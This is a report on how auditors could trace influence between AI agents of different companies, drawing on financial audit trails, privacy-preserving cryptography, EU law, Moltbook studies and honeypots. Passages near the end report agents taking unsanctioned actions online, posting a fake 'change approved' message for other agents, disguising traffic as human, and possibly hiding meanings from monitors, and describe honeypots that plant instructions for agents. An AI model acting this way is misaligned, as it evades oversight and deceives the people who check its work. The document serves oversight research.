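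Alternatively, each company can keep its own records and answer queries about them. US regulators have long worked this way with "blue sheets", which are requests for trading records. Brokers now reply electronically, generally within 10 business days, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Fixed questions can be answered much faster. Finland's Suomi.fi e-Authorizations, an example in Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, lets an online service check in real time whether someone may act for another person or company.

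An investigation is slower because the auditor first has to find out whom to ask. The auditor would learn the names of the supplier and the forecaster from a first round of questions to the retailer, and the link between them from a second round. At 10 business days a round, that takes four weeks, and a loop that ran once each business day would grow 38-fold in that time. If the retailer named 20 trading partners and each of those named 19 more, the third round would go to 380 companies.

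An industry clearing house collects reports from its members, matches them and shares only what the members have agreed to share. It could tell the retailer that the retailer's orders influence the forecasts it buys, without revealing anyone's files. How much the clearing house can find depends on how detailed the reports are. The National Securities Clearing Corporation already gives US regulators daily totals for each clearing member, but the SEC says such reports typically serve only as a starting point because they are high-level and often offset purchases against sales.

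The arrangement that takes the least work in quiet times is to pool nothing until something goes wrong, then let an investigator demand the logs. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) reports that accident investigations and monitoring by transport safety boards sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries. But a warehouse with too many crates is harder to notice than a plane crash and may never count as an incident.

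| Arrangement | What an auditor can ask | How fast | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central repository | Anything the reported fields allow | Usually days after the event | Reporting companies or taxpayers, continuously |
| Queries to each company | Specific questions to known companies | Seconds for a fixed lookup, weeks for an investigation | Each company, to store records and answer |
| Clearing house | Questions the members agreed on | Perhaps the same day | Members, through fees |
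| Access after an incident | Anything about one event, if the logs survive | Often months | The investigator and the companies it questions |

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share indices temporarily lost nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes (CNA, *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*). A trader hedging a shareholding had set an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts. The algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time (WatersTechnology, *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*).

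This rule helped create a feedback loop. High-frequency trading firms bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, and the algorithm responded by selling faster.

Regulators took months to establish this. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's page *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the joint preliminary report to 18 May and the final one to 30 September, 147 days after the crash. The preliminary work alone drew on data about more than 19 billion traded shares, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010). The final account was still incomplete. In 2015, US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel.

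The data was spread across many systems. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) describes regulators trying to "cobble together disparate data" that was often incomplete, inaccurate or late. Blue sheets list only completed trades, so they omit cancelled orders. Records from different systems often had no field in common, so regulators had to match them by hand.

#### How the Consolidated Audit Trail links an order

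Twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed a single repository, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Brokers and exchanges report to it when they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order. A simplified example, in which one broker passes a customer's order to another, looks like this:

| Reported by | Event | Reporter's own ID | ID shared at the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| First broker | Receives an order for 1,000 shares | P1 | |
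| First broker | Sends it to the second broker | P1 | R7 |
| Second broker | Receives it | Q4 | R7 |
| Second broker | Sends it to an exchange | Q4 | S2 |
| Exchange | Receives it | X9 | S2 |
| Exchange | Executes it | X9 | |

R7 joins the two brokers' records, and S2 joins the second broker's to the exchange's. The CAT calls this a "daisy chain" and assigns its own single order ID to all six events. No identifier has to pass from the first broker all the way to the exchange, so the exchange doesn't learn who the first broker's customer was. This is a working example of replacing the trace identifier at each company's border, except that one body can join the records without asking each company for a translation table.

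Both sides report each handover, so the CAT can compare their accounts. Some trading firms want to drop the duplicate reports to save money. The CAT also links orders that brokers combine or split, a problem similar to that of a stock report that reflects hundreds of orders.

Pooling can also reveal totals that no single company sees. The SEC requires anyone who trades at least two million shares in a day to register as a large trader. If someone buys 800,000 shares through each of three brokers in a day, each broker sees only its own 800,000, but a regulator with all three sets of records sees the full 2.4 million. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, made much the same argument when it asked the SEC to use the CAT for this check instead of relying on brokers.

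But the CAT follows each order from start to finish, and a feedback loop involves more than one order. If one investor sells and a second sells because the price fell, the CAT contains two orders with no link between them. The CAT gives the auditor a far better set of events to search for influence, but the auditor still has to infer it. The CAT covers shares and options on them but not futures, so it also wouldn't contain the 75,000 contracts that set off the crash.

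#### Delay, volume and cost

The SEC adopted the CAT rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges declared the system fully implemented in July 2024, 14 years after the crash. Under the deadlines in the SEC's April 2026 release, regulators can see raw data by 8 a.m. on the second day after a trade, and corrected, linked data by 8 a.m. on the sixth. That is much faster than 147 days, but a loop growing by 20% a day would triple in six days.

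The 2016 plan allowed for 58 billion records each trading day. In 2024, the CAT took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day, more than ten times as many. The SEC had estimated annual costs of $55.8 million, but the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. At 2024's volume, that is about $1.60 per million events, excluding what brokers and exchanges spend on reporting. Each record is cheap to pool, but the volume makes the total cost high. Building the system had already cost more than $500 million, according to Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*.

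The 2026 budget is about $156 million. Some of the savings come from service cuts that the SEC (2026) approved in March. The operator can delete all data older than three years and can stop making preliminary links between records unless a regulator asks for them.

#### Disputes over names and bills

The original plan would have put investors' names, addresses and social security numbers in the CAT. The SEC stopped requiring social security numbers in 2020 and the names and addresses of US individuals in February 2025. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and let the operator delete the personal details it already held. The CAT still pools transactions, and regulators can follow one customer across brokers by a coded ID, but they have to ask a broker who the customer is.

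Brokers and exchanges have also fought over who should pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a funding model that let exchanges pass their costs on to brokers. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, the main reason was that the SEC had not adequately justified letting them do so. In March 2026 the SEC approved a replacement that splits the CAT cost of each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Opponents challenged it in court eight days later.

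On 20 November 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the CAT and pay for it with money from Congress. The SEC concluded that shared ownership by 29 exchanges and associations had made the system hard to administer, according to *Letting the CAT in*, a summary by the law firm Katten. Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* reported in August that a change is unlikely before late 2027.

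Some conservatives wanted to abolish the CAT, but the SEC decided that it still needs the system. CNA describes the CAT as the only comprehensive source of its kind and cites its use in prosecuting an alleged $47 million trading fraud.

### What securities markets have that AI agents lack

Brokers must register, and the SEC can demand their records, so it knows who should report to the CAT and can notice if someone doesn't. Agent providers generally need no licence, so a regulator of agents would start without a list of who should report. Stein and colleagues point out that people can also run openly released models on their own hardware, in which case the usage data would be spread among many small hosts and hard to collect at scale.

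Securities orders also fit a few fixed types of message, whereas B might tell C in a paragraph of prose that inventory is running low. Every share has a standard code, but an agent might refer to a product by a name that only one company uses, such as "P-12". Standardisation is incomplete even in finance, where the CAT accepts several data formats and uses computing power to convert them.

A completed share trade is also a natural time to charge a fee. When C reads a public web page, there is no transaction to charge for and nobody who obviously should pay.

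A marketplace or payment network could recreate some of these conditions on a smaller scale. It can set the format of messages, charge a fee on each sale and require companies to register. If A, B and C dealt with one another only through one marketplace, its operator could run the repository with far less data than the CAT handles. The repository would not cover anything the companies did elsewhere, just as the CAT does not cover futures trades.

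### Asking about the loop without opening the files

Cryptography makes it possible to answer a question about several companies' records without putting the records in one place. For example, the auditor or the companies themselves could use it to check whether A, B and C form a loop.

#### Private set intersection

Private set intersection finds the items two lists share without revealing the rest. The supplier and the forecaster both know that B reports to C. The supplier lists the companies that order from B, and the forecaster lists the companies that buy C's forecasts. Any company on both lists may form a ring with B and C. Both lists need to use the same label for each company, such as its registration number, because an agent may use different names at different services.

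Anyone could reverse plain hashes of registration numbers by guessing, so a standard method adds secret keys. If *H*(*x*) is the hash of company *x*, the supplier's secret is *s* and the forecaster's is *f*, the steps are:

1. The supplier sends *H*(*x*)ˢ for each of its customers.
2. The forecaster raises each value to the power *f*, which gives *H*(*x*)ˢᶠ, and returns the results in the same order. It also sends *H*(*y*)ᶠ for each of its own customers.
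3. The supplier raises those values to the power *s*, which gives *H*(*y*)ᶠˢ, and looks for values on both lists.

The order of the powers doesn't affect the result, so a match means that *x* and *y* are the same company. The arithmetic uses a number system in which nobody can practically work backwards to find the secrets.

The supplier learns which of its customers also buy forecasts, and each side learns how long the other's list is. If the forecaster shuffles its replies, the supplier learns how many customers match but not which ones. A million names on each side would require roughly a few minutes of computing and 100 MB of messages. A bigger weakness is that a supplier could learn all of the forecaster's customers by adding every company in the register to its own list.

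A match shows that the retailer deals with both companies, but not whether the same copy of A deals with both or whether the orders are growing.

#### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data while each keeps its own data secret. The three companies could use it to find the loop gain, the product of their agents' responses, without disclosing any individual response.

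Logarithms turn the product into a sum. The natural logarithm of 1.063 is about 0.061, so each company enters 61, counting in thousandths. It splits this into three random-looking parts that add up to 61 if one ignores whole thousands, then keeps one part and sends one to each of the others:

| Number to hide | Part held by the retailer | Part held by the supplier | Part held by the forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
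| Retailer's 61 | 412 | 905 | 744 |
| Supplier's 61 | 130 | 288 | 643 |
| Forecaster's 61 | 777 | 519 | 765 |
| Total, without thousands | 319 | 712 | 152 |

Each company publishes only the total of the parts it holds. These add up to 1,183, or 183 without the thousand, and

e^0.183 ≈ 1.20

The companies now know that the loop amplifies. But if the supplier and the forecaster work together, they can subtract their own numbers from 183 and find the retailer's. A company can also enter a false number, and this method wouldn't detect it.

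This sum takes only a few short messages because the companies already know the ring. Finding unknown rings takes much more computation. With 1,000 agents, a textbook method multiplies a 1,000-by-1,000 table by itself ten times, which requires about ten billion multiplications on hidden numbers. An ordinary search for cycles in open records would take a fraction of a second.

#### Differential privacy

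Differential privacy adds random noise to a published answer so that no one can confidently tell whether a particular company's data affected it. A setting called ε controls the amount of noise. Adding or removing one company's data can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε.

By design, this makes it poor at answering the question about the three companies. With ε = 1, a private yes-or-no answer can be right only

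e / (1 + e) ≈ 73%

of the time, whichever answer is true. Less noise would make it more accurate and less private.

The method works better for questions about large groups. Suppose a marketplace contains 400 rings and the operator limits each company's effect on the count to 10. With the same ε, the noise would shift the count up or down by about 10 on average, so the published number might be 393. An auditor could use such counts to see whether rings were becoming more common, but not where they were. The operator also has to limit how often it answers, because averaging many noisy answers would cancel out the noise.

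All these methods require the companies to agree on a question in advance, so an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for would still want to browse real records.

### Objections to pooled records

Records pooled to find loops could also be used to monitor people. The American Securities Association argued that the CAT's earlier collection of personal data violated Americans' constitutional right to privacy. The SEC asks what controls would stop a member of its staff from monitoring someone out of personal or political hostility. The danger would be greater with records from consumers' agents, which could reveal far more than trades.

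Removing names before the data reaches the pool helps, and regulators' experience with the CAT suggests that they can work without names most of the time. Leaving the data with companies isn't necessarily safer. The Financial Information Forum warned that a reply to one blue-sheet request could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted social security numbers. For loops like the one in the example, a pool could also leave out consumers' agents, but it would then miss any loop that runs through them.

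The operator of a pool would also gain power over the companies that report to it, because it would see more of the market than any competitor. A single break-in could expose every company's records. If a large AI provider or network company ran the pool, it could use the data to its own advantage. US rules forbid commercial use of the pooled CAT data, and an independent operator could work under a similar ban. Several operators could also each hold part of the data, although joining those parts would again take some work. A public body would have less commercial reason to misuse the data, but it has other powers over the companies, and a future government could relax the limits on how it uses the data.

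Companies also worry about exposing trade secrets, such as the supplier's customer list. Stein and colleagues note that even statistics on where companies use AI can reveal opportunities to competitors, but suggest that publishing a limited amount might encourage useful competition. That is a reasonable argument for publishing aggregate figures, but it wouldn't persuade the supplier to publish its customer list. Giving the detailed records only to a regulator would address most of the supplier's concern. However, Stein and colleagues warn that full confidentiality can create conflicts between commercial interests and public safety.

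Competition law poses a more awkward problem. If the five retailers from the earlier example share their current orders to avoid overloading the warehouse, they tell competitors how much they plan to sell. Such exchanges can break the law in the EU and the US, even if nobody intends to fix prices. A neutral body could collect the figures and announce only that the total had passed 1,000 crates. This reveals little about any one retailer when there are five, but if there were only two, each could subtract its own order from 1,000 and learn a lot about the other's.

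Delaying the sharing of data is a common safeguard. US agencies' former guidance for healthcare companies, withdrawn in 2023, treated some surveys run by third parties as safe if the data was more than three months old and other conditions were met. Such a delay would suit a study of past loops, but not an attempt to stop one that grows every day. For live data, companies would probably want explicit permission from the authorities.

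### What the law requires

Several duties in the EU AI Act produce records, mostly for systems it classes as high-risk. Companies that provide or use these systems must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. An authority can demand the provider's logs with a reasoned request. Under this arrangement, each company keeps its own records, and only an authority can ask for them.

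The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them and sooner in the most serious cases. Article 72 comes closest to covering interactions between different providers' systems. It requires providers to monitor their high-risk systems after release and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. But it doesn't give providers the right to see the other systems' logs, which limits what the analysis can find.

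A law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separately had to report serious incidents since August 2025.

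Software that orders crates for a shop probably isn't high-risk under the Act. The 619 unwanted crates also wouldn't normally count as a serious incident, which means something like a death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. So even after 2028, the three companies might have no duty under the Act to log the loop or report it.

The Act does not require companies to share interaction records with one another. The CAT rule does require brokers and exchanges to pool their records for regulators, but only for securities. If A traded shares through a US broker, its orders would already be in the CAT, though the records might not show that an agent had placed them.

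Governments could get some data sooner by other means. The UK's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies and can legally require businesses to answer surveys. Stein and colleagues propose both as models for monitoring AI, but caution that a voluntary scheme may get data mostly from companies on good terms with the government. A survey would also reveal more about how many suppliers use agents than about which agents influence one another.

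#### The ITU's focus group

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telecommunications standards, launched a Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI on 9 July 2026. According to Biometric Update, 54 governments backed the group, and the launch drew more than 400 participants. The group wants to avoid what happened with human digital identity, where national systems still work poorly together.

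The World Bank, which is working with the group, assessed how well existing public systems could check an agent. It found them strong at confirming which person approved an action, only partly able to show on whose behalf an agent acts, and weak at proving that someone is authorized to represent a company. The means to check whether a specific action falls within an agent's authority are still "to be built". The bank also recommends that services keep a register of trusted agents.

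Common names and a register would make it easier for the auditor in any of the four pooling arrangements to match records, and would give the auditor at least a partial list of agents to expect. The group is also considering work on agents' collective behaviour, which is closer to the loop. But it can't issue binding standards; it can only pass its reports to bodies that turn them into international standards. It scheduled its first in-person meeting for 30 November and 1 December 2026 in Paris, with further meetings in Geneva in January and Dubai in May.

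## Interactions that leave no shared record

An auditor would miss some of the influence between agents even if every proposal so far worked, so that agents had names nobody could forge, companies kept complete logs, and a trusted body pooled those logs. Some influence doesn't travel in messages, and some agents don't belong to a participating company.

### A forecast on a web page

Suppose C stops answering requests and instead publishes its forecast each morning on a free web page. A reads the page and then orders from B, but C may never receive any information about A. This is a shared-environment interaction, in which one agent changes something that another later reads.

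The evidence is scattered across three logs. C's log shows that C updated the page at 06:00. The web server's log shows thousands of visits that morning, one from an address belonging to the retailer's cloud company. A's log shows that A opened the page at 07:00, but may not contain the forecast that was on it. By the time the auditor looks, the page has a different forecast. If A got the figure from a news site that copied it, the forecaster's server has no record of a visit from A.

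Prices are even harder to trace. Agent A might react to the market price of a crate, which moves with the orders of several hundred buyers. The auditor can show which price A read, but would need every buyer's orders to explain how that price came about.

The obstacle is mainly economic. Wikis have long kept every version of a page with its author and time, and a server could also record who read which version. An auditor with both records could show that agent A read the 06:00 forecast and placed an order soon afterwards. But the website would pay for the storage while others got most of the benefit, and a log of every reader would be a privacy risk on any site that humans use. A marketplace for agents is a more promising place to start, since it already needs records to settle disputes.

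Agents have left messages for one another in shared places, as the ones that attacked Hugging Face did on their improvised board. In July 2026, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that agents in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet. According to the software developer Simon Willison, these included posting a fake message, intended for the next AI agent, that a code change had been approved. Such a post records what an agent wrote but not who read it.

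### Influence that arrives months later

An agent's memory can outlast the logs that would explain it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control, describes how an agent's software moves its working memory into long-term storage when a session closes. Suppose that in January A reads one of C's forecasts and stores the note "P-12 runs short in winter, order early". The retailer deletes January's logs in July. In November A finds the note and orders 20% more. The November log shows A reading its own memory, but the logs that could link the note to C's forecast are gone.

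The retailer could fix much of this by storing a source and a date with every note. This is technically easy, but the source may be lost when A's software later condenses fifty notes into one, and someone has to pay to keep the older records. As an example of a delayed effect, Chan and colleagues describe an agent that makes a company's hiring decisions over a long period. Its bias might become apparent only when someone compares many companies.

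Information can also pass between agents through retrieved documents. A wholesaler's market report might repeat C's forecast without naming C. If A finds the report in a search, the auditor can draw an arrow from the wholesaler to A but has no evidence that the figure originally came from C.

Influence through training data is the hardest to trace. Suppose a developer trains a new model on web pages that include years of C's forecasts, and the retailer then upgrades A to that model. A may now predict winter shortages without reading any forecast. An auditor could give the old and new versions of A the same inputs and find that the new one orders more, but there is no reliable way yet to trace the increase to particular pages among billions. Developers' reluctance to publish their training data makes this technical obstacle worse.

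One proposed remedy is to mark machine-written content so that people who collect it later can recognise it. A text watermark nudges the model's choice of words into a pattern that software can detect. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report on detecting AI-run cyberattacks for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggest that a watermark such as Google's SynthID-Text could reveal which provider's model wrote a text. It wouldn't necessarily reveal which agent did. Chan and colleagues warn that adversarial users may easily remove watermarks. A forecast of "900 crates" is also too short to carry one. Bollinger and colleagues mention an alternative called LLM tagging, which adds an explicit marker so that other systems can recognise the output as an agent's. A tag could identify C, but only if everyone who copied the forecast also copied the tag.

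### Agents on private hardware

Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that people can download an openly released model and run it as an agent themselves, or combine systems from several companies into one agent. There is then no intermediary between the agent and the outside world to attach an identifier or keep a log, so the agent has these only if its owner chooses to add them.

How much an outsider can see depends on where the parts run. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish four arrangements:

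| Where the agent runs | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|
| In a company's own cloud account | Almost nothing, unless something leaks |
| Inside a software vendor's product | The vendor's general security record |
| On the owner's computer, using a model in the cloud | Connections to the company that hosts the model |
| Entirely on the owner's hardware | "Close to zero" |

The number of agents that belong in the last row is hard to estimate. Bollinger and colleagues cite a count of 8,608 online repositories of models modified to remove safety behaviour, with 43.1 million downloads. This suggests that many people want models they control themselves, but one person can download a model many times and never run it as an agent.

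Chan and colleagues propose that computing providers, the companies that rent out the hardware, oversee large private deployments. Running thousands of agents takes a lot of computing power, which is usually cheaper to rent than to own. A provider that noticed such a deployment could ask the customer to prove that its agents had identifiers or logs.

This would miss many agents that matter to the auditor. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might produce 5 million tokens (pieces of text) a day at a cost of about $75. Suppose each of the forty copies of A produces 10,000 tokens a day. Together they cost

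400,000 / 5,000,000 × $75 = $6

a day. No computing provider would notice that, because the harm depends on the number of crates A orders and not on the amount of computing A uses.

Oversight of this kind also threatens privacy. A handful of companies dominate the computing market, and Chan and colleagues warn that monitoring all their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. A computing provider with poor security could leak the information it collected.

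Services offer another point of control, since even a privately run agent has to order goods from a supplier. The supplier could refuse any agent without an identifier, but the agent might then pose as a person. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which 6 of 30 agents tried to make their web traffic look human, even though they were not malicious. Refusing unidentified agents could also push people towards a few large providers. To make identification easier for people who run their own agents, Chan and colleagues suggest a service like Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free security certificates to websites. They also suggest that courts or regulators could consider such measures when deciding an owner's liability.

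For an agent outside the participating countries, the obstacle is legal. The forecaster might have a complete log of C's activity on a server abroad but no duty to show it to anyone. If C harmed someone, a complaint from the affected company might be the only outside record. Bollinger and colleagues note that incident databases depend on a person noticing something, understanding it and choosing to report it, and that no government or company has committed to following up on the reports.

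### Recorded messages with unrecorded effects

A's log may contain C's whole forecast and A's next order without showing whether the forecast affected the order. Chan and colleagues distinguish visibility from explainability, which concerns why a system produced a particular output. The measures described so far mainly improve visibility.

The gap is widest when an interaction leads an agent not to act. Suppose A was about to cancel a standing order for 100 crates but left it in place after reading a forecast of a shortage. The log shows that the forecast arrived and that A took no action, just as it would if A had ignored the forecast.

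Replaying A with an altered forecast is a partial remedy, but legal and commercial obstacles normally prevent outsiders from doing so. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that the files shaping each agent sit on private machines that the site can't reach. Agents' own memory files typically don't contain everything they have read, so even an owner may lack the records to reconstruct what an agent had seen.

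Messages between models might also carry a hidden meaning that a person reading the log would miss. Reid and colleagues list this among the ways agents could evade monitoring.

### Counting agents on Moltbook

Outside observers can still learn something from agents' public behaviour, and Moltbook gave them an unusually good opportunity. The site opened in late January 2026 as a forum where AI agents post, comment and vote while humans watch. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent every few hours to read the site and decide whether to post. Anyone can collect the posts and see who replied to whom. Researchers began doing so within days.

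Even the number of agents turned out to be hard to pin down:

| What was counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agents claimed on the homepage in February | More than 2.8 million | *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* |
| Agents found in 61 days of posts and comments | 175,036 | *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* |
| Human accounts behind an earlier claim of 1.5 million agents | About 17,000 | *The Moltbook Illusion* |
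| Agents whose regular timing suggested they ran by themselves | 1,510 of 9,838 tested | *The Moltbook Illusion* |

The first figure comes from a screenshot in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). The second comes from *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which collected posts and comments until 29 March. At that point the site reported 2.36 million posts and 14.3 million comments. The site claimed 16 times as many agents as appeared in that collection, so most of its registered agents had probably never written anything.

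*The Moltbook Illusion* used 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from the site's first two weeks to sort agents by the timing of their posts. For each agent, it divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent that posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.18, as one might expect from a timer. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but score about 1.3, which looks more like a person stepping in. Of the agents tested, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1.

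These percentages are less reliable than they look. The test requires at least five posts, which excluded 82% of the agents. There was no list of agents known to be autonomous to check the results against, and signs of human direction in the content, such as promotional language, didn't match the timing. The strongest support is that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the outage described earlier had irregular timing. But owners had to log their agents in again by hand, so this figure may partly reflect which owners were paying attention.

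Automated activity isn't always regular, either. According to *Autoreflection* (2026), an account called eudaemon_0 wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, nearly a fifth of them less than a second after the one before. Moltbook suspended the account for failing a test meant to prove it was an AI, then reinstated it. The site's checks also failed to keep people out; *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that people had bypassed verification to run spam campaigns.

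*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* concludes that nobody can tell from its data whether an account is autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one. That seems much safer than the statement in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) that no human users take part. One person can also run several agents, as *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) points out. Four accounts that posted in a coordinated rhythm wrote 32% of the comments in the early data for *The Moltbook Illusion*, and 39% of the comments in its full dataset had no author's name.

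Moltbook's public records also omit most reading. Two agents usually first came into contact when one found the other's post in the site's feed and commented on it. An agent that read a post without commenting left no trace in the data. Many of these agents also work elsewhere as personal assistants or programmers, so one could read a post about shortages on Moltbook and place an order somewhere else.

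### Searching for traces in public

Bollinger and colleagues looked for open-source intelligence, meaning evidence that anyone could gather without a company's cooperation. They interviewed 14 experts and listed 12 observable traces. They prioritized conversations with AI systems that users publish, unexpected connections or copies of an AI system on the internet, and differences between what a system reports and what it does. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has already used published conversations to document hundreds of incidents.

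That collection shows that certain kinds of behaviour occur, but its size depends on what people notice and decide to share. It would probably not include the three-company loop, because the retailer's buyer has seen only a reasonable order.

The experts had most confidence in monitoring traffic to the companies that host leading models. An agent on private hardware has to contact one of these companies each time it consults such a model. Bollinger and colleagues call this the most reliable detection point, but acknowledge that such traffic is now so common among ordinary developers that little can be learned from its volume alone. Observing it generally requires access to a network, so the method is only loosely "open source". It also wouldn't expose the loop, since A consults its model just as often when ordering 619 crates as when ordering 100.

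They rate activity at an inhuman pace as a weak sign because it is easy to mimic, which is another reason for caution about sorting Moltbook's agents by their timing. They describe open-source methods as a complement to closed records such as companies' internal logs. When they published in June 2026, they knew of no confirmed loss of control on which to test their ideas. A month later, OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, which might provide a test.

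### Decoy services

Researchers can attract agents with a honeypot, a decoy service that has no legitimate users, so almost anything that contacts it is suspicious. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) described a decoy server with hidden instructions that a language model might follow but a person or simple script would not. They also timed the replies, because an agent answers faster than a person. In about three months they recorded 8,130,731 attacks and 8 potential agents.

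By December 2025 the totals on the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, had risen to 16.6 million attempts and 14 potential agents, three of which had passed both tests. The dashboard lists only seven internet addresses for the 14, so they may represent fewer than 14 agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that by early 2026 attempts had passed 21 million but the number of agents hadn't changed.

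These results show that at least a few agents were attacking servers by themselves, but such agents may not have been rare. The decoy attracted mostly indiscriminate scanning, and a more capable agent might have chosen better targets or ignored the hidden instructions. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions, so this kind of detector may miss more agents as models improve.

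Pasquini and colleagues' own decoys instead make the agent supply evidence to get what it wants. One holds fake passwords and releases them only if the agent names its model and writes a short explanation of what it is doing. Software then compares the wording with samples from known models. It identified the right model among 15 candidates about 90% of the time. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the names became unreliable, but the wording still helped to identify the models. When the software relies on wording, it picks the closest match among the 15, so it could mislabel any other model.

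A supplier could use this idea by asking for a written reason with each large order. The reason might reveal which model an unidentified buyer used, though not which company the buyer belonged to. A decoy would be less useful for finding the loop, because A, B and C are doing ordinary business and have no reason to visit one.

Other decoy studies have similar limits. *OllamaDrama* (2026) used a decoy of a privately run model server to record attempts to exploit such servers, but couldn't show how many real ones were running agents. *Optional Traps* (2026) observes that few studies compare a system that has decoys aimed at AI agents with an equally well-protected system that has none, so there is little evidence on how much the decoys add.

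Two decoy networks could give a rough estimate of how many agents both had missed. Suppose one detects 50 agents, the other detects 40, and 10 are on both lists. The second network detected 10 of the first one's 50, or 20%. If it also detected 20% of all agents, there are about 40 / 0.2 = 200, and both networks missed about 120 of them. This requires recognising the same agent at both networks, and it assumes that an agent that avoids one is no more likely to avoid the other. Agents that can recognise decoys would probably avoid both, which would make the estimate too low.

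### Influence or resemblance?

Counts like these can show how often something happens in a particular place, but they are much weaker evidence of why it happens. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month and concluded that they respond to social rewards and converge on their communities' norms. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) attributes the distinct language of agent communities to agents gathering where others already write as they do. Under either explanation, an observer would find agents in the same community writing alike.

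The auditor faces the same ambiguity. Retailers who worry about shortages are more likely to read C's page, but also more likely to over-order even without it, so their orders would follow C's forecasts even if no agent used them. Replies don't prove influence either. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) cautions that reply links show association, not causal intent. Two agents could also write similar comments because both had read the same popular post. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of Moltbook posts received 96.64% of the upvotes.

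*The Moltbook Illusion* tried to measure how influence fades along a chain of replies by fitting curves to features of the posts, such as their length. In threads begun by apparently autonomous agents, the average length was 67 words for opening posts, 68 for first-level replies and 38 for second-level replies. Only 267 threads reached the second level, and a short reply can be as strongly influenced as a long one.

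To establish cause, someone has to change what the agents see, or use an outside event that does so. *Temporal-Causal Unity as an Operational Framework for Collective Dynamics* (2026) lists randomised exposure to messages and unplanned changes to a platform among the suitable designs. The forecaster could toss a coin each morning and, on heads, delay C's forecast until after A had placed its daily order. If A ordered an average of 130 crates on days with a fresh forecast and 118 on the others, over enough days to rule out chance, the forecast probably accounted for the difference. A heatwave couldn't explain it, because the coin toss decides which days have a fresh forecast regardless of the weather.

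The experiment needs only the supplier's record of A's orders, not A's log or the retailer's cooperation. But it involves deliberately giving some customers worse service, and the same technique could be used to learn how to manipulate them. *Temporal-Causal Unity* recommends informed consent and independent ethical review for interventions on individuals. Asking the retailer for consent would reveal that somebody was studying A, and the retailer might then change how A orders.
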